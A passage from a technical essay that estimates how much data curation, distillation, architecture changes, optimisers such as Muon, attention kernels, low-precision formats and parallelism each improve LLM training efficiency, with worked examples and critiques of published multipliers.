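Qwen3's corpus was both larger and better targeted, so its results don't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. The controlled comparisons isolate quality by holding the number of tokens fixed, and they still show a substantial gain. However, Ho and colleagues estimated progress from models' loss on text, and a corpus aimed at exam questions may do little to reduce that loss. Millidge's argument is therefore stronger for benchmark scores than for loss. The Epoch AI newsletter post describes his case as plausible but probably not the full explanation, since some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still find very fast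 progress.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The Epoch AI post gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. If an analyst counts only the student's compute, the multiplier is about 33x.

The 33x figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which is most of the total. Suppose the teacher took 100 units of compute and the student 3. A developer who wanted only one model would use 103 units to get one slightly worse than the teacher. If ten students share the teacher, the total is 130 units, compared with 1,000 for training ten full models, so the multiplier is 7.7x. It approaches 33x only when the number of students is very large, or when somebody else has already trained the teacher.

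The Epoch AI post adds that distillation does not extend the frontier. A developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities in a smaller one with less compute, but cannot use it to make a second 10²⁵ FLOP run match one 33 times larger. Multiplying a distillation gain by gains from architecture or kernels would therefore exaggerate what the next large model can do. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes proposes that distillation mostly explains the falling cost of running models of a given quality.

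Filtering also takes compute that is easy to overlook, though much less of it. Scoring all of FineWeb for educational value took 6,000 H100 hours, as much as five of Wang and colleagues' 100-billion-token training runs. That is a lot for a small experiment but negligible for a large model.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how good a model could get from a fixed stock of text with unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens from DCLM. The standard approach, repeating the text and enlarging the model, soon failed because the models began to memorise the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss from this approach was about 3.75.

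Kim and colleagues fixed this with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorisation. They used weight decay, which moves every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They next trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 as both the size and the number of models increased.

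Kim and colleagues estimated how many tokens the standard approach would need to match these losses. Regularisation with larger models was equivalent to 2.29x the data, and adding ensembles raised this to 5.17x, with both figures extrapolated to infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, was equivalent to 3.75x. The gain stayed roughly constant in runs with up to 1.6 billion tokens, though they describe the fits as noisy.

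The best settings for an ensemble differed from those for a single model. Training each member for more passes over the text, with less weight decay, lowered the limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. A team that tested ensembling with the single-model settings would have underestimated its value.

The 5.17x is a saving in data, and achieving it takes a great deal of compute. Even with only eight passes over the text, training five 1.4-billion-parameter models takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens would suit a model of 10 million parameters, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train. The ensemble uses more than 5,000 times as much compute, so the 5.17x does not belong in the product rule as *b*. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to run the result. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter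 model on the outputs of an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

### A finite stock of text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3 per cent while training compute grows fourfold. Filtering also limits the supply. Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion of their 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per cent. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Chinchilla was trained on in 2022. Training a model on as many tokens as Llama 3 8B would take more than 11 passes through the dataset.

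Patel and Han suspect that filtering also helps large models less. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may be able to learn from mediocre pages with little loss. For a large model, strict filtering would also force developers to repeat the text dozens of times, which Patel and Han say works worse than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. They did not test this at large scale. Li and colleagues' correlations do not rule out a smaller benefit for large models, because the best corpus can stay the best while its lead shrinks as models grow.

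New text can come from paid experts or from other models, but Patel and Han did not measure how much either helps. Better use of existing text would delay the need for more. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the number of tokens should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold each year, the number of tokens should double. At that rate, a one-off gain of 5.17x would cover about two and a half years of growth, and only for a developer with thousands of times more compute than the text would normally justify.

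## Network architecture and optimisers

Developers can change the network and the rule that trains it while keeping the training text fixed. A new architecture can make each parameter more useful, change the number of FLOP per token, or both. A new optimiser mainly affects how much the same network learns from each token. Most measured multipliers for a single change of either kind fall between 1x and 2x, and they depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the older method.

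### Four changes to the Transformer

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed to the first. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running list of numbers for the token, which passes from layer to layer.

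SwiGLU, a gated activation, changes the feed-forward part. The older version multiplies the token's numbers x by a matrix W₁, applies a curved function called GeLU, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. SwiGLU adds a third matrix V:

older version: W₂ · GeLU(W₁x)

SwiGLU: W₂ · (Swish(W₁x) ⊙ Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Swish(W₁x) acts as a gate on Vx. Swish is close to zero for large negative inputs, so wherever W₁x is strongly negative, the matching entry of Vx has almost no effect.

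Rotary encoding represents word order in attention by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. The original Transformer marked absolute position by adding sine and cosine values to each token. If the rotary angle is θ per position, a query at position 5 turns by 5θ and a key at position 3 by 3θ, and position affects their match only through the difference, 2θ. Tokens at positions 105 and 103 have the same difference, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what "two words back" means at each place in a text.

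Normalisation rescales a token's numbers to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, and the simpler RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. The placement matters more than the formula. If F is the attention or feed-forward part, the two options are:

after the layer: x ← Norm(x + F(x))

before the layer: x ← x + F(Norm(x))

In a post-norm transformer, every layer rescales the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. In a pre-norm transformer, the residual stream passes from the bottom of the network to the top without rescaling, which usually makes training more stable.

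A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained a model of this kind at the chip maker NVIDIA. In each expert layer, the router picks six of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. The model has 30 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 3 billion, so N in the 6ND formula is about 3 billion. Training the model takes about as many FLOP as training an ordinary ("dense") model of 3 billion parameters, although the chips need enough memory for all 30 billion.

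### Measuring one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured the first three changes, the optimiser, and the schedule that shrinks the step size during training in separate ablations. Their test model had 3.6 million parameters and saw 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of Chinchilla's budget. They swapped one component at a time and retrained with step sizes of about 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01, trying values outside this range if the default of 0.006 was not the best. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

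| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm after the layer → before it | 1.87x |
| Stochastic gradient descent → AdamW | 1.67x |
| Sine-and-cosine positions → rotary | 1.44x |
| GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| LayerNorm → RMSNorm (both before the layer) | 1.09x |
| One common step-size schedule → another | under 1.05x |

A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these are gains in a very weak model. The rotary gain may also depend on passage length, which was only 128 tokens here. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 10 to 30 per cent for rotary encoding. They also describe the baseline inconsistently, saying that it uses GeLU but also that it is identical to their "modern" Transformer, which uses SwiGLU. It is therefore unclear which activation the other components ran with.

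In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on larger models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained a baseline for 50,000 steps, then counted how many steps a changed model needed to match its final loss. Rotary encoding gave a gain of 1.87x in the smaller model and 1.35x in the larger one. Gundlach and colleagues found 1.44x at 3.6 million parameters, so the gain shows no steady trend with size, and differences in set-up probably matter more. Adding layer normalisation gave 1.84x and 1.42x. The 1.84x is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 1.87x only by coincidence, since they moved the normalisation rather than adding it.

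The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), but its reported gain of 0.96x would make it slightly worse. Rotary encoding reached a lower loss than layer normalisation but has a smaller multiplier. The losses and multipliers can't both be right under the stated method, so the larger model's figures are weak evidence about how gains change with model size.

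### How much mixture of experts saves

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture of experts, because the router is hard to train properly in a tiny model. They estimated from published comparisons that it reduces training compute by 2x or less. Sanderson and colleagues, also using published results, estimated a reduction of 7x to 11x.

The 11x figure comes from comparing the chip time used to train two models. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million and performed similarly or worse. But the models also differ in their chips, number formats, attention design and training text. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge several of these differences and consider the 7x figure more reliable. That figure comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained 7 times faster than a dense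 model with the same FLOP per token.

The 7x may still be too high as a compute multiplier. A small dense model eventually runs out of capacity, and training it for longer then helps very little. A developer with 7 times the compute would instead train a larger dense model, which would probably match the mixture of experts with less than that. Sanderson and colleagues also cite a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts that matched Llama 2 7B with 40 per cent of the compute, a gain of 2.5x. Around 2x therefore seems a safer estimate for the models of that period. However, Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts, and the gain from those may grow with scale.

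### Components that the ablations leave out

These ablations cover only about half a dozen changes, while recent models combine dozens. DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention (which stores keys and values in compressed form), mixture of experts and low-precision arithmetic, none of which is in the table. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, uses its own variant of the Muon optimiser, which the table also omits.

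Gundlach and colleagues reply that their study covers progress between 2012 and 2023, and both models came later. That is a fair defence of their historical total. But they also concede that they may have missed earlier innovations that are little known or poorly covered in the literature, which would include a company's unpublished work. Thirty changes with gains of 1.05x each would give 4.3x if their effects multiplied, and an ablation of this size could easily miss all of them.

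### What an optimiser does

The optimiser combines the gradient (the slopes that the backward calculation finds for all the parameters) with information stored from earlier steps to produce an update. It then multiplies the update by the step size, usually called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

Optimisers differ mainly in how they produce the update. Stochastic gradient descent uses the gradient itself, often averaged over recent steps. Adam stores two running averages for every parameter w, one of its slope g and one of the slope squared:

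m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the step size, β₁ and β₂ set how much weight the averages give to earlier steps, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one parameter has a steady slope of 10 and another a steady slope of 0.001, stochastic gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second. Adam divides each parameter's average slope by the slope's typical size, so both move by about η. If a slope keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter barely moves. AdamW adds weight decay, the small pull towards zero that Kim and colleagues increased in their data experiments.

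Adam handles every parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices. Muon works on each matrix as a whole. It keeps only the running average of the gradient, itself a matrix M. Mathematically, a matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value:

M = UΣVᵀ

The momentum matrix M can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the patterns in the update and Σ contains their strengths. A few patterns usually dominate, so an ordinary update changes the network mostly along those patterns. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the patterns but makes their strengths nearly equal.

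Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales M down and applies a short series of matrix multiplications, usually five times over, which has the effect of passing each strength s through the formula

s ← 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Starting strengths of 0.995, 0.1 and 0.01 all end at about 0.7 after five rounds. In practice, developers use Muon for the matrices inside the layers and AdamW for everything else, such as the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. SOAP is the other optimiser that often appears in these comparisons. It rotates each gradient matrix so that its axes line up with the main patterns in recent gradients, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back.

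### How much Muon saves

The best-known claim for Muon comes from Moonshot AI. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) compared it with AdamW on five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, a multiplier of about 1.9x. The researchers searched for the best AdamW settings, then scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's so that they could reuse those settings.

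Muon as first published did not scale this well. Liu and colleagues found that its advantage shrank in longer runs on larger models because some parameters kept growing, and they restored it by adding weight decay. Even with weight decay, Muon's fitted loss curve is slightly less steep than AdamW's, with an exponent of 0.052 against 0.054. The two curves imply that Muon's gain falls from about 2.2x for the smallest model to 2.0x for the largest, but the difference between the exponents could be due to chance.

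In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains when they tuned every optimiser equally carefully. They compared eleven optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimiser they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. This search took too much compute for the largest models, so they extrapolated the best settings from smaller models. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, a full search lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the extrapolated settings.

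| Parameters | Best speed-up over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | up to 1.4x |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3x |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1x |
| 7 billion (extrapolated for Muon) | none |

These speed-ups are measured in tokens. For a given model, the speed-up in FLOP is the same, apart from the optimiser's own computation. The fastest optimisers, including Muon and SOAP, all work on whole matrices. At 1.2 billion parameters, however, a minor variant of AdamW called NAdamW did about as well as Muon and SOAP, and none of the three produced better benchmark scores than plain AdamW.

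Other estimates of Muon's efficiency gain over AdamW are both lower and higher. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.11x to 1.18x. *Muon* (2025), which studies mixture-of-experts models with latent attention, reports that Muon needs only 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's FLOP, a gain of 1.92x to 2.08x, and that the gain rises slightly as models grow.

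The reason the estimates differ is not settled. Liu and colleagues tuned AdamW but not Muon, so a poor AdamW baseline doesn't obviously explain their result. Batch size, the number of tokens in each training step, may be part of the reason. Two variants of Adam beat Muon in a rival benchmark by Semenov and colleagues. Wen and colleagues suspect this is largely because that benchmark's most thorough tests used small batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, whereas their own batches had at least 400,000.

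### How poor tuning creates a false multiplier

Wen and colleagues found that many papers had compared a new optimiser with AdamW run at the GPT-3 recipe's step size of 0.0006, which is much too small for a model of about 100 million parameters. Raising only the step size made AdamW up to 2x faster.

A new optimiser that is exactly as good as well-tuned AdamW would seem to give 2x against the old recipe, but a developer who already tunes AdamW would gain nothing by switching. An optimiser with a real advantage of 1.3x would seem to give 2.6x. The product rule also compounds the error. If two research groups each tested a different idea against this baseline, tuned only their own version and reported 2x, multiplying their results would give 4x, even though both had only corrected the same step size.

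Giving both optimisers identical settings doesn't make a comparison fair. The best weight decay is about 0.6 for Lion, a memory-saving optimiser, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would put at least one at a disadvantage. Small tuning errors can also reverse a ranking. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests on a 520-million-parameter model, doubling SOAP's step size from its best value wiped out most of its lead over Mars, a variant of Adam. Tuning the baseline isn't always enough either. The original paper on the optimiser Sophia tuned AdamW's step size, but its code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best step size for AdamW unusually small. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant gain from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

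The ranking of two optimisers can also change near the end of training, because loss falls quickly when the step size shrinks. Wen and colleagues therefore compare only finished runs. Liu and colleagues' largest comparison was between two unfinished runs of a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, one for each optimiser, after 1.2 trillion of a planned 5.7 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored 37.2 against 29.3 on a coding test and 60.4 against 60.2 on MMLU, but the step size had not yet come down, so the final gap could have been different.

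### Muon in large models and on real chips

Khona and colleagues give the best evidence on larger models. They trained a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon, with batches twice as large, reached a lower training loss than AdamW. The model trained with Muon averaged 63.5 on coding tests, against 59.0 with AdamW, but AdamW gave the better score on mathematics, 84.0 against 80.8. They don't convert the results into a compute multiplier, and they matched the size of the updates instead of tuning each optimiser separately, so the comparison doesn't meet Wen and colleagues' standard. Still, it is some evidence against the extrapolation that Muon's advantage disappears by 7 billion parameters.

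Muon also takes more computation per step. For an n × n matrix, five iterations of its formula take about 30n³ FLOP, while the forward and backward passes for a batch of B tokens take 6n²B FLOP. Muon therefore adds about 5n/B as a fraction of the ordinary computation. This is about 0.6 per cent for Liu and colleagues' largest dense model, which was 2,560 wide and had batches of about 2 million tokens. For a model 384 wide with batches of 4,096 tokens, it is 47 per cent.

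Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tested a model of that second kind, with 33.6 million parameters, and one with 17.7 million. For the same number of tokens, Muon's test loss was lower than AdamW's by 7.0 per cent in the larger model and 4.8 per cent in the smaller one. But with the basic version of its code, Muon took up more than half of the training time, compared with about 9 per cent for AdamW. When both had equal time, AdamW finished 3.6 per cent ahead in the smaller model and about level in the larger one. A small experiment can therefore favour different optimisers depending on whether researchers compare them at equal tokens or equal time. Akhtar and colleagues warn that the equal-time ranking doesn't carry over to large models or faster code.

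Akhtar and colleagues also measured how much each optimiser depends on tuning, using 23 combinations of settings for each. A developer who picked one combination at random would do worse than the best combination by an average of 13.7 per cent with Muon and 7.5 per cent with AdamW. If the developer tried ten at random and kept the best, both figures would fall below 1 per cent. A team that can do only one or two trial runs may therefore get a much smaller gain from Muon than the published multipliers.

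Several developers have nevertheless switched to Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Their choice suggests that switching is worth the effort for large models, but we can't tell from it whether the gain is 1.1x or 2x.

### Benefits outside the training multiplier

Some changes save few or no FLOP in a successful run but make a successful run more likely. Gundlach and colleagues put RMSNorm and step-size schedules in this group. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent at batch sizes above 128 passages, so the 1.67x in their table, measured at a batch size of 64, understates AdamW's benefit to a developer who needs large batches. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of Portuguese language models chose between AdamW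 alone and AdamW combined with Muon by comparing how much the size of the gradient jumped from step to step. They adopted the combination, which cut this volatility from 0.191 to 0.077.

Instability can also appear only at scale. The standard version of SOAP saves work by updating its rotation only every ten steps or so, without using the newest gradient. With the large batches Khona and colleagues used, this caused temporary spikes in the loss of a 621-million-parameter model and made training fail for an 8-billion-parameter model. Suppose one run in five fails halfway and has to start again, and the second attempt always works. On average, training then takes 10 per cent more compute than a clean run. A change that prevents these failures is a 1.1x improvement in compute efficiency, but an ablation that compares only completed runs would measure it as 1.0x.

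An optimiser that works well with larger batches could let a developer finish training weeks earlier with the same number of FLOP. Doubling the batch lets the developer spread each step over twice as many chips and finish in about half as many steps. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW's results got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP still performed well at batches of up to 100 million tokens.

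Other changes matter mainly for long passages. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the work. One form of sparse attention compares each token with only about √n of a passage's n tokens. This reduces the comparisons roughly a thousandfold for a passage of a million tokens, but only about thirtyfold for one of 1,000 tokens, where attention is a small part of the total compute. In Sanderson and colleagues' 50-million-parameter model, sparse attention had a multiplier of 0.52x, meaning the model needed nearly twice the compute to reach a given loss.

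Multi-query attention makes a trained model cheaper to run. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory and reads them for each new token. Attention normally runs as several parallel heads, each with its own keys and values. Multi-query attention gives all the heads one shared set, so a model with 32 heads stores 1/32 as much. In the original experiments, which Sanderson and colleagues summarise, training speed and translation quality hardly changed, but generation time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. If a developer spends as much on generating text as on training, and generation becomes 12 times cheaper, the total bill falls by 46 per cent. The training multiplier for the same change is about 1x, and it was 0.67x in Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model.

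## Kernels, number formats and use of the hardware

Better kernels, shorter number formats and better ways of splitting work between chips make training faster without reducing the FLOP a model needs. They raise utilisation and the peak rate in the cost formula.

### Why moving data takes time

Developers train most large models on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. A kernel copies its inputs from the chip's main memory into small memories beside the arithmetic units, does its calculation, and writes the result back. According to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the main memory of the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The small memories are about ten times as fast but together hold only about 20 megabytes.

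Whether arithmetic or memory limits an operation's speed depends on how many FLOP it performs per byte moved. An A100 can perform roughly 300 trillion FLOP and move roughly 2 trillion bytes per second, so it must do about 150 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 1,400 FLOP per byte, so arithmetic is the limit. Adding the same two matrices takes one FLOP for every six bytes, so memory is the limit. The arithmetic units run at about a thousandth of their peak rate during the addition, and making them faster would not speed it up.

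The usual fix is to fuse several operations into one kernel, which loads the numbers once, performs all the operations, and writes the result once.

### FlashAttention

Attention benefits greatly from this because its intermediate results are much larger than its inputs. For a passage of n tokens, the network matches every query with every key, which gives an n × n table of scores. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials in its row, giving weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is the weighted sum of the values. With 1,024 tokens and 64 numbers per query, as in the language model GPT-2, the table has 16 times as many entries as all the queries together. Standard code writes this table to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads them back to compute the output.

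FlashAttention works on small blocks and never stores the whole table. The difficulty is that softmax needs a row's total, which isn't known until the last block. The kernel therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the total of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values (O). In the form that recent versions use, the steps are:

1. Load a block of keys and values into on-chip memory and compute its scores.
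2. If the block contains a new largest score, update m and multiply ℓ and O by e^(old m − new m).
3. For each score s with value v, add e^(s − m) to ℓ and e^(s − m) × v to O.
4. After the last block, divide O by ℓ.

Suppose one block has scores 2 and 0 with values 10 and 20, and the next has a score of 3 with value 30. After the first block, m is 2, ℓ is 1.135 and O is 12.71. The new maximum is 3, so ℓ and O are multiplied by e⁻¹, and adding the third token brings ℓ to 1.418 and O to 34.67. Dividing O by ℓ gives 24.46, the same as processing the whole row at once. Apart from rounding, FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention, so the model learns just as much from each token.

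The backward calculation needs the attention weights again, and FlashAttention recomputes them instead of storing them. When Dao and colleagues tested this on a medium-sized GPT-2, the FLOP for attention rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The new kernel ran 5.7 times faster despite doing 13 per cent more arithmetic, so it would look slightly worse than the old one if they were compared by FLOP alone.

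How much a new kernel speeds up a whole training run depends on the code it replaces. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as common implementations did, but beat the existing training speed record for BERT-large, another language model, by only 15 per cent.

It also depends on the chip. NVIDIA's B200 performs 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP per second, against about 1 quadrillion for the older H100. But in each clock cycle, each of its processors computes no more exponentials and reads no more bytes from on-chip memory than the H100's. FlashAttention-3, written for the H100, doesn't run on the B200. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) rewrote the kernel around the new bottlenecks in *FlashAttention-4*. Their version calculates 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials with a polynomial on ordinary arithmetic units, which work alongside the special exponential units. It also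 skips the rescaling in step 2 when the largest score has risen only a little, and corrects for this at the end.

FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 1,613 trillion FLOP per second, or 71 per cent of the B200's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, but NVIDIA adopted many of the same techniques in later versions, which now perform similarly. A developer who updates cuDNN therefore can't count FlashAttention-4 as a further 1.3x speedup.

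Newer gains are smaller. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, improved on FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3 per cent. For the kind of attention language models use, in which each token draws only on earlier ones, the backward calculation was 8.0 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4's and the forward calculation was 1.5 per cent slower.

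### Amdahl's law

A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a training step. Suppose the step takes one unit of time, and a fraction p of it becomes s times faster. The step now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, if attention takes 20 per cent of the step and becomes 3 times faster, the step takes 0.8 + 0.067 = 0.867 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.15x. If a different 30 per cent becomes 3 times faster instead, the speed-up is 1.25x. With both changes, the step takes 0.5 + 0.067 + 0.1 = 0.667 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.50x. This is slightly more than the product of the separate gains, 1.44x, because shortening attention raises the other part's share of the step from 30 to 34.6 per cent, so speeding up that part now gives 1.30x rather than 1.25x.

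The gain from speeding up a slice is still limited by that slice's share of the step time. Even if attention took no time, the speed-up would be 1.25x, and removing both slices would give 2x. Repeated work on the same slice soon brings little further gain. If the attention kernel that is already 3 times faster becomes twice as fast again, the whole step speeds up by only 4 per cent.

*ScaleFold* (2024) breaks down the training time of AlphaFold, a protein-structure model. Attention took 34 per cent of each step, layer normalisation 14 per cent, and the optimiser with related routines 15 per cent. Perfect kernels that cut these times to zero would speed up training by 1.52x, 1.16x and 1.18x separately. Multiplying those limits gives 2.07x, which underestimates the 2.70x speedup from all three together.

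Amdahl's law assumes that the parts run one after another, but modern kernels run several at once. For one block of attention on a B200, Zadouri and colleagues calculate 1,024 clock cycles of matrix multiplication, 1,024 of exponentials and 768 of reading on-chip memory. If all three overlapped perfectly, the block would take 1,024 cycles. Halving the time for either matrix multiplication or exponentials would then show no gain when tested alone, but halving both would cut the block to 768 cycles, a 1.33x speedup.

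An exact kernel and better training data act on separate factors of the training time, so their gains should multiply almost exactly. But a change of architecture can alter the share of that time each operation takes. If a developer replaces half of the attention layers with layers that need less compute, a faster attention kernel saves less time.

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose changes to code and automated tests score them. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used to train Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

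These two figures are consistent if the kernel took about 5 per cent of training time. At 1.23 times the speed, a kernel takes 18.7 per cent less time, and 18.7 per cent of 5.3 per cent is 1 per cent. If Google DeepMind rounded to 1 per cent from a figure between 0.5 and 1.5, the kernel's share was between about 3 and 8 per cent. The announcement doesn't give the share, so this shows only that the claim is plausible. With a share of 5.3 per cent, even an infinitely fast kernel would speed up training by less than 6 per cent. Still, on a run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, which took 30.8 million chip-hours, a 1 per cent reduction would save about 600,000 dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour.

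### Fewer bits per number

Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones, and increasingly to 8 or 4 bits. Halving the bits halves the data to move and usually lets chips do at least twice as many operations per second, but it also makes rounding coarser. The 4-bit format described in Skarupke's *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives, so a 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, reduces the rounding error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale.

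*Quartet II* (2026) tested NVFP4 training on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained at 52,000 tokens per second, 1.85 times the 28,000 it reached with 16-bit numbers. About 60 per cent of the time went on operations that the 4-bit method doesn't affect. That must refer to the faster run, because if 60 per cent of the 16-bit run had been unaffected, Amdahl's law would have limited the speed-up to 1.67x. Even if the 4-bit operations took no time at all, the faster run would speed up by at most another 1.67x. Models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters, which don't fit on that card, gained 1.48x to 1.68x, with larger models gaining more.

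Pretraining with 4-bit numbers is faster but produces a slightly worse model. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.94 per cent higher under NVIDIA's 4-bit NVFP4 recipe than with 16-bit numbers. An added correction reduced the gap to 0.59 per cent. In the same study, the two formats gave comparable results when used to fine-tune a model that was already trained.

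With Hoffmann and colleagues' floor and exponents, making up the 0.59 per cent gap at this loss would take about 1.2x the compute, so a speed-up of 1.5x would shrink to about 1.25x. With Gundlach and colleagues' values, it would take about 1.6x, which would cancel the speed-up. Neither set of constants was fitted to this model, and the speed-ups come from a different 4-bit recipe. Still, multiplying a 4-bit speed-up by the gains from data and architecture overstates the total unless the developer first adjusts the speed-up for the loss in quality.

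### Splitting the work across chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, more than ten 80-gigabyte H100s can hold. Training also needs memory for the optimiser's running averages and the intermediate results. Developers therefore split the work across chips in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips processes different text and shares its gradients with the others. In tensor parallelism, several chips each do part of the same matrix multiplication. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the next.

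All three leave chips waiting. Suppose a pipeline has k stages and divides each batch into b pieces. The last stage can't start until the first piece reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. The share of time each chip spends idle is

idle share = (k − 1) / (b + k − 1)

With 8 stages and 32 pieces, this is 18 per cent. With 16 stages, it rises to 32 per cent. Doubling the batch to 64 pieces lowers it to 19 per cent, but very large batches can make training less effective. Khona and colleagues found that Muon copes better than AdamW with large batches. This therefore matters for utilisation too, and a test on a single chip would miss the benefit.

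Engineers also overlap communication with arithmetic. Skarupke describes kernels that send the results of one block of a matrix multiplication over the network while computing the next. He warns that this work is difficult, and that splitting a model over too many GPUs can badly reduce performance.

### Utilisation in published training runs

Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP the model needs per token, then dividing by the chips' peak rate. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that this figure falls when chips wait for memory, even if monitoring software shows them as busy.

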